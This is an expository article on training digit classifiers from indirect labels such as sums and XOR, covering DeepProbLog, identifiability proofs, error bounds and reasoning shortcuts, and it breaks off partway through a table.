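# Learning to read digits from sums, puzzles and other indirect signals, and what this shows about generalisation

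## Digit images, indirect labels and two kinds of accuracy

Learning from indirect labels means training a neural network to recognise single things from labels that describe something else, usually a fact about several things at once. Researchers often study it with images of handwritten digits. For example, the network may receive two images and the sum of their digits, or a Sudoku grid made of images and a label saying that the grid is valid, but it never receives a label for any single digit. In some of these set-ups, it learns to recognise digits about as well as a network trained with a label for every digit. In others, it gives the right answer for whole examples but misreads the digits in them, and the error may show up only when the task changes.

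### MNIST and the digit classifier

Nearly all of this work uses MNIST, a collection of 70,000 small grey-scale images of handwritten digits, each 28 pixels by 28, with a label from 0 to 9. *The MNIST Database* describes how LeCun, Cortes and Burges built it from two older sets belonging to NIST, the US standards agency. Census Bureau employees had written one set and high-school students the other. NIST had intended the employees' digits, which were much cleaner, for training and the students' digits for testing. The three researchers wanted results that did not depend on that choice, so they drew equally on both sets for their 60,000 training images and their 10,000 test images. They also made sure that nobody's handwriting appeared in both training and test images, so a good test score means that a classifier can read digits by people whose handwriting it was not trained on.

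A digit classifier is a network that turns one image into ten probabilities, one per digit. *Score-Based Martingale Posteriors for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) has a typical example, modelled on LeNet-5, a design from the 1990s. The input is 784 numbers, the brightness of each pixel. Two convolutional layers slide small 5-by-5 filters over the image, so that a filter tuned to some piece of a stroke responds to it wherever it occurs. Further layers combine these responses into ten scores, s₀ to s₉, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

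p(k) = exp(s_k) / (exp(s₀) + exp(s₁) + … + exp(s₉))

The probabilities are all positive and add up to 1. The network's reading of the image is the digit with the highest probability. The network has 47,154 adjustable numbers, or parameters, which is very few by current standards.

Ordinary training supplies the correct digit with every image. A loss function measures how badly the network's probabilities fit the labels, and gradient descent repeatedly changes each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, usually using a small random batch of images at a time. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) compares this to finding the bottom of a valley in the dark by letting a ball roll a little way, stopping it, and letting it roll again. The ball may settle in a hollow that is not the lowest point, but with digit labels this rarely matters much. LeCun, Cortes and Burges list a test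 error of 12% for a plain linear classifier and 0.95% for LeNet-5, which is why accuracy is usually given as about 99%. *On Linear Separability of the MNIST Handwritten Digits Dataset* (Hajnal, 2026) gives the best published accuracy as 99.91%, from several convolutional networks voting together, compared with an estimated human accuracy of about 99.8%.

Decades of tuning on the same 10,000 test images have made these numbers look slightly better than they should. The original test set had 60,000 images, but 50,000 of them were never distributed. *Cold Case* (Yadav and Bottou, 2019) reconstructed the missing images. A LeNet-5 variant had 0.82% error on the familiar test images and 1.08% on the reconstructed ones, so "about 99%" is still accurate.

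### Hidden digits, answer labels and rules

A learner can also be trained without digit labels. For example, it might be given images of a handwritten 3 and a handwritten 5, along with the number 8. The hidden digits are 3 and 5, which the experimenter knows but withholds from the learner. The answer label is 8, which the learner does get. The rule is the function that links the hidden digits to the answer label, in this case addition. Bembenek and Murray (2024), in *Symbol Correctness in Deep Neural Networks Containing Symbolic Layers*, use this example for what they call the canonical task of the field. They describe a neurosymbolic model, which combines a neural network for perception with explicit rules for reasoning. The network reads each image, and a small program adds the two readings.

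A label of 8 narrows the two digits to nine ordered pairs, from 0 and 8 to 8 and 0, but nothing in a single example favours 3 and 5 over the other eight. The learner has to work out individual digits from many examples in which the same shapes appear in different pairs.

In *Learning from Aggregate Observations*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2020) write the general case as y = T(z₁, …, z_K), where the z's are the hidden values, T is the rule and y is the answer label. T can be addition, or it can return the largest value in a set or whether two values are equal. Each T sorts the possible combinations of hidden values into groups that share an answer, and the coarser the groups, the less information a label gives about those values. Addition sorts the hundred ordered pairs of digits into nineteen groups, while a rule that reports only whether the two digits match sorts them into two. The framework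 also assumes that the label depends on the images only through the hidden values. If a label also depended on the thickness of the pen, the digits alone would not determine it.

### Missing, noisy and indirect labels

Learning from indirect labels is a form of weakly supervised learning, which means training without one correct label for every item. Zhou, in *A Brief Introduction to Weakly Supervised Learning*, divides the subject by what is wrong with the labels. Some labels may be missing, for example when people have annotated only a few of the images downloaded from the internet. Some may be false because an annotator was careless or tired. Some may be too coarse, for example when a photograph has a label for the whole scene but none for the objects in it. Wang, Niu and Sugiyama (2026), in *Recent advances in weakly supervised learning*, still use this division and call the three types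 incomplete, inaccurate and inexact supervision.

The digit experiments use coarse labels. Every example has a true label, but it describes something other than the single digit. With noisy labels, by contrast, the learner has to discount some of what it receives. Labels from a weaker model also count as noisy. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) trained strong language models on such labels in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, but they point out that the errors depend on the example and are harder to deal with than uniform noise.

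Some indirect labels can reasonably be classified in more than one way. Suppose an image comes with a short list of candidates, "3, 5 or 8", exactly one of which is right. Wang, Niu and Sugiyama count this as inexact supervision, whereas *FastBUS* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) groups it with noisy labels and puts labels on pairs and labels on larger groups under separate headings. When two digits are added, the answer label 8 resembles a list of candidates, since each image could be any digit from 0 to 8. But the two digits depend on each other, so if the first is a 3, the second must be a 5. Most of what a network can learn from sums comes from this kind of dependence.

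Zhang and colleagues give three reasons why indirect labels arise in practice. Labelling every item may cost too much. A hospital or statistics office may publish only totals for small groups, to protect privacy. And sometimes nobody has the individual labels, because only an outcome was recorded. The standard example of this third case is drug design, which Zhou describes. A molecule can fold into many shapes, and it works as a drug if at least one of them is right. Chemists know which molecules work but not which shape is responsible, so a model has to learn about shapes from labels on whole molecules.

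### Right answers from wrong digits

A model that learns from answer labels can be scored in two ways. Answer accuracy is the share of examples whose answer label it predicts correctly, and digit accuracy is the share of images whose hidden digit it predicts correctly. For a single example, Bembenek and Murray call a model "output correct" if the final answer is right and "symbol correct" if the digits it passes to the rule are right. If the rule is right, correct digits guarantee a correct answer, but a model can also reach the correct answer from wrong digits, for example by reading a 3 and a 5 as two 4s, which also add up to 8.

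When a classifier reads digits properly, its answer accuracy should be lower than its digit accuracy. Suppose it reads 99% of digits correctly and its mistakes are independent. Then it reads both digits in a pair correctly about 98% of the time (0.99 × 0.99), and mistakes that cancel out add very few correct answers. An adding model with 98% answer accuracy but much less than 99% digit accuracy must be getting some answers right without reading both digits correctly.

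A network can predict every indirect label correctly while misreading every digit. This can happen when the images show only 0s and 1s and the label for each pair is their XOR ("exclusive or"), which is 1 if the two digits differ and 0 if they are the same. A network that reads every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0 still gets every label right, because swapping both digits doesn't change whether they differ.

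| | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True bits → XOR | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 | 1, 0 → 1 | 1, 1 → 0 |
| Bits as read → XOR | 1, 1 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 | 0, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |

Answer accuracy is 100% here, but digit accuracy is zero. Random guessing would score about 50% on the digits, so to get every one wrong, the network must tell the two shapes apart perfectly and swap their names. Matched accuracy, which scores the readings after renaming the learned classes to best fit the true digits, would be 100%.

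Bembenek and Murray, who give this example, stress that better training cannot resolve the ambiguity. The two ways of naming the shapes fit the answer labels equally well, so more images, a different network or a better algorithm will not favour either. Choosing between them requires information from elsewhere, such as some prior training on labelled bits or the knowledge that 1s are more common than 0s. In *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2026), Marconato, Morettin and colleagues call a wrong reading that still produces correct answers a reasoning shortcut. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces such shortcuts to symmetries in the rules, of which the symmetry of XOR is a very simple example.

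The swapped network's misreadings don't affect its XOR answers, but they matter when the rule changes. One advantage of keeping perception separate from the rule is that a model that reads digits correctly can have its addition program replaced with subtraction without further training. If the swapped network's XOR rule is replaced with AND, which gives 1 only if both bits are 1, the network answers 1 for two 0s and 0 for two 1s, and is right only on the mixed pairs. If all four combinations are equally common, answer accuracy drops from 100% to 50%, although nothing in the network has changed.

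*Deep Learning for Physicists* explains that in binary addition, XOR gives the last digit of the sum of two bits and AND gives the carry. If the answer label had been the whole sum, the swap would have failed immediately, because two 0s read as 1s would have added up to 2. Whether correct answers show that the digits were read correctly depends a great deal on how much of the sum, or of any other rule's result, the label includes.

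### Symbol grounding

The swapped network attaches the symbol "1" to the wrong pictures. How symbols become attached to anything is an older question, which the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad named the symbol grounding problem in 1990. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) describes it as the problem of how an AI system's internal representations could have meaning independently of the people who interpret them. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) retells Harnad's example of a person who knows no Chinese and has only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. That person can match characters to other characters in a way that may look perfect to an observer, but no entry connects a character to a thing in the world.

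Harnad's remedy, as *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) summarises it, was to combine a network that learns from the senses with a symbolic system. The network would tie a basic stock of symbols to the objects they name, and the symbolic system would build everything else by combining those symbols. Each needs the other, because the symbolic system's names refer to nothing on their own and the network cannot combine its names. The digit-adding model is a small example of this arrangement. It also shows that the arrangement does not settle which name goes with which image. When the model gets feedback only on its final answer, any matching of names to images that produces the right answers is equally acceptable in training.

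Marconato and colleagues suggest that programmers easily overlook this because a symbol in an ordinary logic program means what its author says it means. Their example is a self-driving car that must stop for a pedestrian or a red light. A network trained only on "stop" and "go" can classify pedestrians as red lights and still stop every time. Suppose someone then adds a rule that lets the car proceed in an emergency if no pedestrian is in the road. In an emergency, the car could classify a pedestrian as a red light, conclude that no pedestrian is present, and drive on.

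Bembenek and Murray found that some papers count any workable mapping from images to symbols as a solution if it generalises, while others require one particular mapping. The swapped XOR network meets only the first standard. The stricter standard seems more sensible for digits, so "grounding" here means attaching the symbol "3" to images of threes.

### Why digits make a good test bed

In the driving case, someone would have to label every pedestrian and red light in the recordings before anyone could tell how the network had classified them. MNIST already comes with digit labels. The experimenter hides them during training and uses them for scoring, so measuring digit accuracy takes no extra labelling. Scoring still has to account for which digits appear in training. For instance, *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) trains on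 sums of the digits 0 to 4 and measures digit accuracy only on images of those digits, since the network has had no chance to learn the rest.

Digits are also easy to recognise. A small network trained on ordinary labels reaches about 99% accuracy, so if the same network reaches only 40% when trained on sums or puzzles, poor perception is probably not the cause. Two explanations remain. The answer labels may not determine the digits, as with XOR, so the wrong reading fits the training data as well as the right one. Or the labels may determine the digits, but gradient descent has settled in a local minimum and missed a better solution. These problems need different fixes, and on harder images it would be difficult to tell either of them from poor perception.

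The pattern of mistakes also helps. Hajnal tested whether a flat boundary, the simplest kind a classifier can draw, separates the images of two digits without error, for all 45 pairs of digits in the MNIST training set. It does for 38 pairs. The seven exceptions are 8 paired with 2, 3 or 5; 3 paired with 2 or 5; and 9 paired with 4 or 7. These are mostly pairs a person might confuse in bad handwriting. A classifier that sometimes takes a 4 for a 9 may have been given a badly written 4. But a flat boundary does separate 0 from 1, so handwriting doesn't explain why a network would read nearly every 0 as a 1.

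## Two digits labelled with their sum

Learning digits from sums became a standard test after *DeepProbLog* (Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues, 2018) used it to demonstrate a programming language of the same name. The network learns from pairs of MNIST images labelled with their sum, such as a 3 and a 5 labelled 8, and the addition rule is built in.

### The marginal likelihood loss

DeepProbLog extends ProbLog, a logic programming language in which facts can have probabilities, by letting a neural network supply those probabilities. For addition, the programmer writes a single rule: two images add up to Z if the first shows a digit X, the second shows a digit Y, and Z is X + Y. The same digit classifier reads both images, one at a time.

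Call its probabilities p_A(i) for image A and p_B(j) for image B. Because the network reads the images separately, the model multiplies the two numbers to get the probability of the pair (i, j). The probability of a sum s is the total over all pairs that add up to s, and the loss is minus its logarithm:

P(s) = Σ p_A(i) × p_B(s − i), over every i for which i and s − i are both digits

L = −log P(s)

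This is the marginal likelihood loss. "Marginal" means that the formula adds up the probabilities of all possible values of an unobserved quantity, here the pair of digits. The loss is zero when all the probability lies on pairs with the right sum, whichever pairs those are.

To find the gradient, DeepProbLog turns the rule into a circuit of additions and multiplications and passes each probability through it together with its derivatives. Ordinary backpropagation then carries the gradient through the network. The circuit's structure depends only on the sum, so 19 circuits, one for each possible sum, are enough for the whole training set (Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues, 2019, longer journal version).

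### One training step

Suppose image A shows a 3, image B shows a 5, and the label is 8. For A, the half-trained network assigns a probability of 0.6 to 3 and 0.4 to 5. For B, it assigns 0.5 to 5, 0.2 to 3 and 0.3 to 2. Only the pairs (3, 5) and (5, 3) add up to 8 and have a probability above zero.

| Pair (A, B) | Probability | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 5 | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 | 79% |
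| 5, 3 | 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 | 21% |
| Total | 0.38 | 100% |

The likelihood is 0.38 and the loss is −ln 0.38, or 0.97. The shares in the last column act as credit. Write r(k) for the credit that goes to digit k in a given image. Differentiating the loss through the softmax gives a simple formula for the slope of the loss with respect to the network's score for that digit:

∂L/∂s_k = p(k) − r(k)

For a 3 in image A, this is 0.60 − 0.79 = −0.19. Gradient descent therefore raises A's score for 3 by 0.19 times the learning rate and lowers its score for 5 by the same amount. In the same units, image B's score for 5 rises by 0.29 and its score for 3 by 0.01. Its score for 2 falls by 0.30, because a 2 in B would need a 6 in A, and the network assigns no probability to A being a 6.

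With an ordinary digit label, r(k) would be 1 for the correct digit and 0 for the rest. Training on the sum is therefore like training on a digit label that depends partly on the network's current predictions.

At the start, those readings contain no information. If the network gives every digit a probability of 0.1, a label of 8 spreads credit evenly over the digits 0 to 8. Over many examples, the right digit still gets the most credit, because it fits every sum in which the image can appear, while each wrong digit fits only some of them. An image of a 0 can have any label from 0 to 9, depending on its partner. The digit 0 fits all of these labels, 1 fits all except 0, and 9 fits only the label 9. Averaged over all partners, 29% of the credit goes to 0, 19% to 1 and 1% to 9. The advantage is smaller in the middle of the range. For an image of a 5, 14% of the credit goes to 5 and 12% each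 to 4 and 6. A single image may occur in only one pair, but images of the same digit look alike, so the shared classifier averages the credit across them.

### Why complete sums determine the digits

Suppose that all hundred ordered pairs of digits occur in training and that the model gets every sum right. Let a(i) be the digit it reports for images of the digit i. A pair of equal digits i and i has the label 2i. A shared classifier reports a(i) for both images, so

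a(i) + a(i) = 2i, which means a(i) = i.

This holds for all ten digits, so only the intended labelling fits, and the digits are identifiable. The proof uses only the ten pairs of equal digits, which make up about a tenth of randomly drawn pairs. If training covers only some of the hundred pairs, other labellings may fit too.

The proof assumes that the network reads every image of a 3 in the same way. It might instead read neat 3s as 2s and untidy ones as 4s, and a neat 3 with an untidy 3 would still add up to 6. A slightly longer argument removes the assumption. Let e(x) be the reading of image x minus its true digit. A correct sum for images x and y requires e(x) + e(y) = 0. Suppose the network gets the sum right for every pair among three images x, y and z. Then e(x) = −e(y) and e(y) = −e(z), so e(x) = e(z). But the pair x and z also requires e(x) = −e(z), so all three errors must be zero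 and all three readings are correct.

Splitting its probability between two digits for an image doesn't help the network either, because the predicted sum is then split too, and some probability falls on a wrong answer. Marconato and colleagues cite a general theorem that, for probabilistic models such as DeepProbLog, no mixture of relabellings fits the training data if no single wrong relabelling does.

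### Two classifiers, or one that reads both images

With a separate classifier for each position, the argument from equal digits fails. Suppose the first classifier reads digit i as a(i) and the second reads digit j as b(j). A pair of 3s now requires only that a(3) + b(3) = 6, so the classifiers could read it as a 2 and a 4. If every sum is right, then a(i) − i = j − b(j) for all i and j. The left side doesn't depend on j, so both sides equal some constant c. The first classifier therefore reads every digit c too high, and the second c too low.

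With all ten digits in both positions, c must still be zero, because no reading can be above 9 or below 0. But this now depends on which positions include 0 and 9. If the first position shows only the digits 1 to 9 and the second only 0 to 8, the first classifier can read every digit one too low and the second every digit one too high. They then get every sum right with a digit accuracy of zero.

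A single network that takes in both images together has far more freedom, because it can report any two digits with the right sum and choose them differently for each true pair. Marconato and colleagues point out that such a model might swap the left and right digits, which never changes the sum. It could also report every pair that sums to 8 as "0 and 8". If n pairs share a sum, there are nⁿ ways to map those pairs to one another. Multiplying over all 19 sums gives about 5 × 10⁷⁸ relabellings that get every answer right, and only one of them is intended.

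So the sums determine the digits largely because the network applies the same classifier to each image separately. More training data would not substitute for this design.

### How answer errors limit digit errors

The proof above applies to a model with perfect answers, but real models make some mistakes. *On Learning Latent Models with Multi-Instance Weak Supervision* (Wang, Tsamoura and Roth, 2023) shows when a low answer error guarantees a low digit error, for any rule and any number k of images. The condition is that k copies of one digit must never give the same answer as k copies of another. For k = 2, for example, the answer for (2, 2) must differ from the answer for (9, 9). Addition meets this condition, but XOR does not, because (0, 0) and (1, 1) have the same answer.

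Tsamoura (2024), in *Training neural models using logic*, uses an extreme case to explain why this condition is necessary. In this case, every training image is a 2, and the network reads them all as 9s. Under addition, the mistake produces a wrong answer, 18 instead of 4. But if the rule gave the same answer for two 2s as for two 9s, the training data could not reveal the mistake. A guarantee that covers every possible mix of digits has to cover this one too.

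It is also sufficient for a shared classifier. Let E(i, j) be the probability that a random image shows an i and the network reads it as a j. If the images are independent, the chance that all k of them show an i and the network reads them all as j is E(i, j)ᵏ, and the condition ensures that the answer is then wrong. There are 10 × 9 = 90 ways to mistake one digit for another, and adding up over all of them leads to

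digit error ≤ (90ᵏ⁻¹ × answer error)^(1/k)

As the answer error approaches zero, so does the digit error, but the bound is very loose. With two images, it allows a digit error of 95% when the answer error is 1%, and 9.5% even when the answer error is 0.01%. The proof counts only the rare cases in which the network makes the same mistake k times in one example.

Sums have a second useful property, which is that changing any one digit always changes the sum. Wang and colleagues use it to prove a stronger result, in which the digit error is at most proportional to the answer error once both are small. With two digits, simple arithmetic gives the actual numbers. Let e be the digit error, and suppose that the model answers by adding its two readings. It is right if both readings are right, which has probability (1 − e)², or if one reading is too high and the other too low by the same amount. The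 second case has probability at most e²/2, reached when misreadings are equally often too high and too low. Therefore

answer accuracy ≤ (1 − e)² + e²/2

An adding model that gets 99% of sums right must read about 99.5% of digits correctly. A model that reads only 20% of digits correctly can get at most 36% of sums right. When the same classifier reads both digits, high accuracy on the sums of new, randomly drawn pairs is therefore very good evidence that it reads the digits correctly.

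Wang and colleagues also calculated how many training examples are enough to bring the digit error below ε. Under the general bound, this number grows roughly as 1/εᵏ for k images, so with two images, halving the error takes about four times as many examples. For sums, the stronger result reduces the growth to about 1/ε, so halving the error takes about twice as many.

These guarantees assume that some classifier of the chosen type gets every answer right, and that the learner has found one with no wrong answers on its training examples, which gradient descent may fail to do. The guarantees also change when there are several classifiers. Wang and colleagues give the example of training data in which the first image is always a 1 and the second always a 7. Two separate classifiers could read them as 7 and 1, and every sum would still be correct. Their theorem for several classifiers therefore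 also assumes that none of the classifiers is wrong every time.

### What DeepProbLog achieved

Manhaeve and colleagues used a small convolutional network with about 44,000 parameters. They compared DeepProbLog with an ordinary convolutional network as a baseline, which sorts pairs of images directly into the 19 possible sums without being given the addition rule. The table gives the answer accuracies from the journal version.

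| Training pairs | Baseline | DeepProbLog |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 93.46% ± 0.49 | 97.20% ± 0.45 |
| 3,000 | 78.32% ± 2.14 | 92.18% ± 1.57 |
| 300 | 23.64% ± 1.75 | 67.19% ± 25.05 |

If the network's mistakes on the two digits are independent, getting 97.20% of the sums right corresponds to reading about 98.6% of digits correctly, close to the 99% that such a network reaches with ordinary digit labels. With 3,000 pairs, the same calculation gives a digit accuracy of 96%.

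The rule matters most when data is scarce. Manhaeve and colleagues attribute this to the baseline having to learn a hundred combinations of digits, while DeepProbLog has to learn only ten digits. Part of the advantage comes from using the same layers for both images. In the 2018 experiments, the main baseline took the two images as input joined into one picture. A second baseline, which applied the same convolutional layers to each image separately, learned faster and was more accurate, but still did worse than DeepProbLog.

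Reusing the network gives more direct evidence that it reads digits correctly. Manhaeve and colleagues put the network they had trained on single-digit sums into a program for adding two-digit numbers. Without further training, the program got 93.36% of those sums right, compared with 95.16% for a model trained on two-digit sums from the start.

Another experiment tested the effect of wrong labels by replacing a fraction of the sums with random numbers from 0 to 18. With 60% of the labels replaced, DeepProbLog's answer accuracy on clean test data was still 92.90%, while the baseline's had fallen to 52.67%. With 80% replaced, DeepProbLog fell to 46.42%, but a version whose program allowed for random labels reached 73.22% and estimated that 80.3% of the labels were random. Random sums don't consistently push the model towards any particular reading of an image, so it can still learn from the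 correct labels when they are in the minority.

Longer sums need not be harder to learn from in practice, although they are in theory. Wang and colleagues trained digit classifiers on weighted sums, in which each digit is multiplied by a fixed weight. When the model was given the weights, digit accuracy stayed above 98% even with ten digits per sum.

### Semantic loss and fuzzy logic

Semantic loss, also from 2018, starts from a logical formula. For a sum of 2, the formula is "A is 0 and B is 2, or A is 1 and B is 1, or A is 2 and B is 0". The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the formula is true, given the network's outputs. Since each image shows only one digit, at most one of the three alternatives can be true, so the formula's probability is the sum of theirs. The loss is therefore the same as the marginal likelihood loss, unless an implementation treats "A is 0" and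 "A is 1" as separate statements that could both be true.

Adding up every combination soon takes a lot of computation, because four digits already have 10,000 combinations. Some systems therefore keep only the few most probable ones. Wang and colleagues tested this on a harder version of the task, in which the model also had to learn how much weight each of the two digits had in the sum. NeuroLog, a system that uses semantic loss, reached 97% digit accuracy with all combinations but 48% with only the top five. If the right pair is not in the top five early in training, it gets no credit, so its probability can't easily rise. But another system, Scallop, reached 97% while keeping only the most probable pair, so the loss of accuracy depends a good deal on the implementation.

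Fuzzy logic replaces probabilities with degrees of truth between 0 and 1, and it has several versions of "and" and "or". In one version, "and" takes the smaller of two values and "or" takes the larger. In the worked example, this gives "A is 3 and B is 5" the value 0.5, "A is 5 and B is 3" the value 0.2, and the whole formula the value 0.5. Only B's value for 5 affects this result, so image A gets no gradient from the example. Another version multiplies for "and" and uses x + y − xy for "or", which gives 0.30 + 0.08 − 0.024 = 0.356. This is lower than the true probability of 0.38 because x + y − xy allows for both alternatives being true at once.

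Marconato and colleagues show that the choice among these methods does not affect which relabellings fit the data. All of them match ordinary logic when the network is certain of its readings, so any relabelling that gets every answer right under one gets every answer right under the others. The methods do produce different gradients during training, which affects how fast the network learns and how likely it is to get stuck. On sums that keep only a remainder, *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* reports that DeepProbLog often had the best digit accuracy but took about ten times as long to train as the other methods.

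### How training can fail anyway

Since credit depends on the network's current readings, wrong readings can reinforce each other. If the images are the same 3 and 5 with the label 8, but the network gives each image a probability of 0.9 of being a 4 and 0.1 of being the correct digit, then the pair (4, 4) has a probability of 0.81 and the pair (3, 5) has 0.01. The wrong pair therefore gets 99% of the credit, and the update makes the network even more certain of both 4s. The loss on this example is only 0.20, compared with 0.97 in the earlier example, where the network favoured the right digits.

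Other examples can correct the mistake. If an image of a 3 is paired with a 0 that the network reads reliably, the label 3 trains the network to read the first image as a 3. But when the network misreads most digits, few images are paired with one it reads reliably, and training may get stuck in a local minimum.

In the experiments with unknown weights, accuracy depended heavily on the starting point. With three digits per sum, NeuroLog reached 61% digit accuracy from a random start, and 97% when Wang and colleagues first trained the network on 16 images with digit labels. Those 16 labels alone gave only 58%, so the network still learned much from the sums. The same 16 labels raised Scallop's accuracy from 21% to 97% when it used only the most probable combination. In theory, sums of this kind determine the digits even when the weights are unknown, but training from a random start often failed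 to find them. DeepProbLog's results with 300 pairs varied by 25 points either way, which may have a similar cause.

A network sometimes gives several classes the same label. Manhaeve and colleagues saw this in a simplified poker game, where the model had to learn to recognise playing cards from the odds of winning. Four of ten runs failed. In some of these, the network swapped two kinds of card, such as queens and aces, and in others it labelled both queens and kings as kings.

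Complete collapse onto one digit gives a high loss when the answer label is a number, because a network that reads every image as 0 gives almost no probability to any sum except 0. It gives no loss in another task from the journal version, where the sum is a third image. For images of a 3, a 5 and an 8, the only training signal is that the first two digits add up to the third. Reading all three as 0 satisfies this, since 0 + 0 = 0. If a(i) is the digit assigned to images of i, the rule requires a(i) + a(j) = a(i + j), so every a(i) must be i times a(1). Since a(9) cannot be more than 9, a(1) is either 0 or 1. If all such sums occur in training, exactly two relabellings fit, the intended one and all zeros. Because all zeros fits the training signal perfectly, a better search would not avoid the collapse.

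Without a correction, the network quickly learned to read every image as 0. Manhaeve and colleagues added a penalty that is high when the network's average output over a batch of images favours a few digits, and low when the average is spread evenly. The network can still be certain about each image, as long as it doesn't give them all the same label. Training still collapsed with a penalty weight of 2, sometimes reached the right solution with 4, and always did with 8. The penalty is needed only until the network reads reasonably well.

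### A test in which no run succeeded

A recent experiment seems to contradict most of these results. Song and Hoehndorf (2026), in *Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, trained several models ten times each on 30,000 pairs of digits labelled with their sums. They measured digit reading with the F1 score, which combines the share of a digit's images that the model finds with how often it is right when it reports that digit. A perfect score is 1. They called a run near-perfect if its F1 was above 0.85 when the model chose its digits to fit its own predicted sum.

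| Model | Answer accuracy | Digit F1, network alone | Near-perfect runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog, modified | 52.6% | 0.215 | 0 of 10 |
| Semantic probabilistic layer | 98.5% | 0.213 | 0 of 10 |
| Song and Hoehndorf's method | 98.8% | 0.498 | 9 of 10 |

The semantic probabilistic layer, a related method, builds the addition rule into the network's last layer. A model that was also trained with digit labels reached an F1 of 0.991, so the difficulty did not come from the images.

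Song and Hoehndorf's set-up differed from the original in at least two ways. They replaced DeepProbLog's softmax with independent yes/no outputs, one for each digit in each position, to make it comparable with the other models. They also sorted each pair so that the smaller digit always came first, an order their own method is built to prefer. They attribute the failures to models swapping the two digits, because the sum doesn't show which one belongs on the left.

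The low F1 scores in the first two rows probably have different causes. The modified DeepProbLog got nearly half the sums wrong, so it had not fitted its answer labels, whereas the original got 97% right with the same number of pairs. The new independent outputs may be the cause. In a softmax, raising the probability of a 3 lowers that of every other digit, but with independent outputs this happens only if something else in the loss causes it. Song and Hoehndorf give no results for a softmax version in the same set-up, so this is a guess.

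The semantic probabilistic layer fit the sums but misread most of the digits. A shared classifier that reads each image separately and adds the two readings could hardly do this. With a digit accuracy of 20%, it would get at most 36% of sums right by the bound above, and F1 is close enough to accuracy here for the comparison to hold roughly. Nor could such a classifier swap the digits, since it never sees the other image. Sorting the pairs would make no difference, because addition ignores order and sorting keeps the pairs of equal digits. The results make much more sense if the outputs for one position could draw on both images. Song and Hoehndorf describe convolutional layers shared between the two positions, but do not specify how the outputs connect to them.

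If the network received both images, swapping the two digits is only one of the very many ways it could have relabelled them. If swapping were the only one, and as likely as not, about half the runs should have ended up in the right order, but none did. The preference for sorted digits helped, since removing it lowered the F1 of Song and Hoehndorf's method from 0.498 to 0.260. Even with it, the network alone misread many digits, and the near-perfect runs depended on combining its outputs with the predicted sum and the known order.

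Other recent experiments with the usual design don't show this failure. *NeSyCat Torch* (2026) reports about 97% digit accuracy from sums alone, averaged over 15 runs. *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries* (2026) used a shared classifier and unsorted random pairs, and all ten runs got more than 99.8% of their training sums right, so none got stuck near 53%. The training figure is weaker evidence that the networks learned to read digits, because they could have memorised some of the sums. The 6,000 training pairs came from a pool of 15,000 images, so most images appeared once or not at all.

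## Sums drawn from only a few digit pairs

The proof that sums determine the digits relied on pairs of equal digits, such as two 3s labelled 6. Training data may lack these pairs and most others. If 0 appears only with 6 and 2 only with 8, a network can misread all four digits and still get every training sum right. Simple algebra gives the exact number of possible misreadings from the pairs that occur.

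### Counting the readings that fit

*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) formally defines reasoning shortcuts. A network has learned a shortcut if its digit probabilities reach the highest possible likelihood on the training answers but differ from the true digits. Requiring the highest likelihood excludes ordinary mistakes, such as those of a half-trained network that takes some 4s for 9s. That network gets some sums wrong, and more training or more data can correct it, whereas a network with a shortcut has no wrong training answers to learn from.

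Write g for the true digits in an example, T for the rule and a for a relabelling, so that a(g) is what the network reports. The number of relabellings that fit is

N = the number of a for which T(a(g)) = T(g) for every digit combination g in the training data

The intended relabelling always fits, so N is at least 1, and the number of shortcuts is N − 1. This counts only deterministic shortcuts, in which the network always gives the same true digits the same labels with full certainty. The number of candidates for a depends on the network. If it processes both images together, a can map each pair of digits to any pair, which gives 10²⁰⁰ candidates. A shared classifier relabels each digit separately, which leaves 10¹⁰.

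The count assumes that every image shows one definite digit, however odd the handwriting, and that the digits fully determine the answer. It also treats the training data as unlimited, so that a network can't succeed by memorising images. Under these assumptions, Marconato and colleagues prove the theorem on mixtures mentioned earlier: if N = 1, assigning each image its true digit is the only way to reach the maximum likelihood. The theorem doesn't guarantee that gradient descent will reach the maximum, and it doesn't cover digits that never occur in training.

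An experiment with all hundred digit pairs agreed with the count. Marconato and colleagues trained DeepProbLog, semantic loss and logic tensor networks (which use fuzzy logic), and for each they collected 30 models that fitted the sums almost perfectly. With a classifier that read each image separately, for which N = 1, none of the models learned a shortcut. With a network that took in both images together, 97% of the DeepProbLog models, 83% of the semantic loss models and all of the logic tensor networks learned one.

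### Eight equations with 36 solutions

The same paper uses a task called MNIST-EvenOdd, in which even a shared classifier can go wrong. Its 6,720 training examples come from only eight equations, or 16 of the hundred ordered pairs:

0 + 6 = 6, 2 + 8 = 10, 4 + 6 = 10, 4 + 8 = 12

1 + 5 = 6, 3 + 7 = 10, 1 + 9 = 10, 3 + 9 = 12

No equation contains both an even and an odd digit, so the two lines are separate problems. For the even digits, suppose that the network reads a 0 as d. The equations then fix everything else, one after another:

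a(0) = d

a(6) = 6 − d

a(4) = 10 − a(6) = 4 + d

a(8) = 12 − a(4) = 8 − d

a(2) = 10 − a(8) = 2 + d

All five values must lie between 0 and 9. The reading of 0 requires d to be at least 0, and the reading of 4 requires d to be at most 5. The other three digits don't restrict d any further, so there are six solutions.

| d | 0 read as | 2 read as | 4 read as | 6 read as | 8 read as |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
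| 0 (true digits) | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| 3 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 3 | 5 |
| 4 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 2 | 4 |
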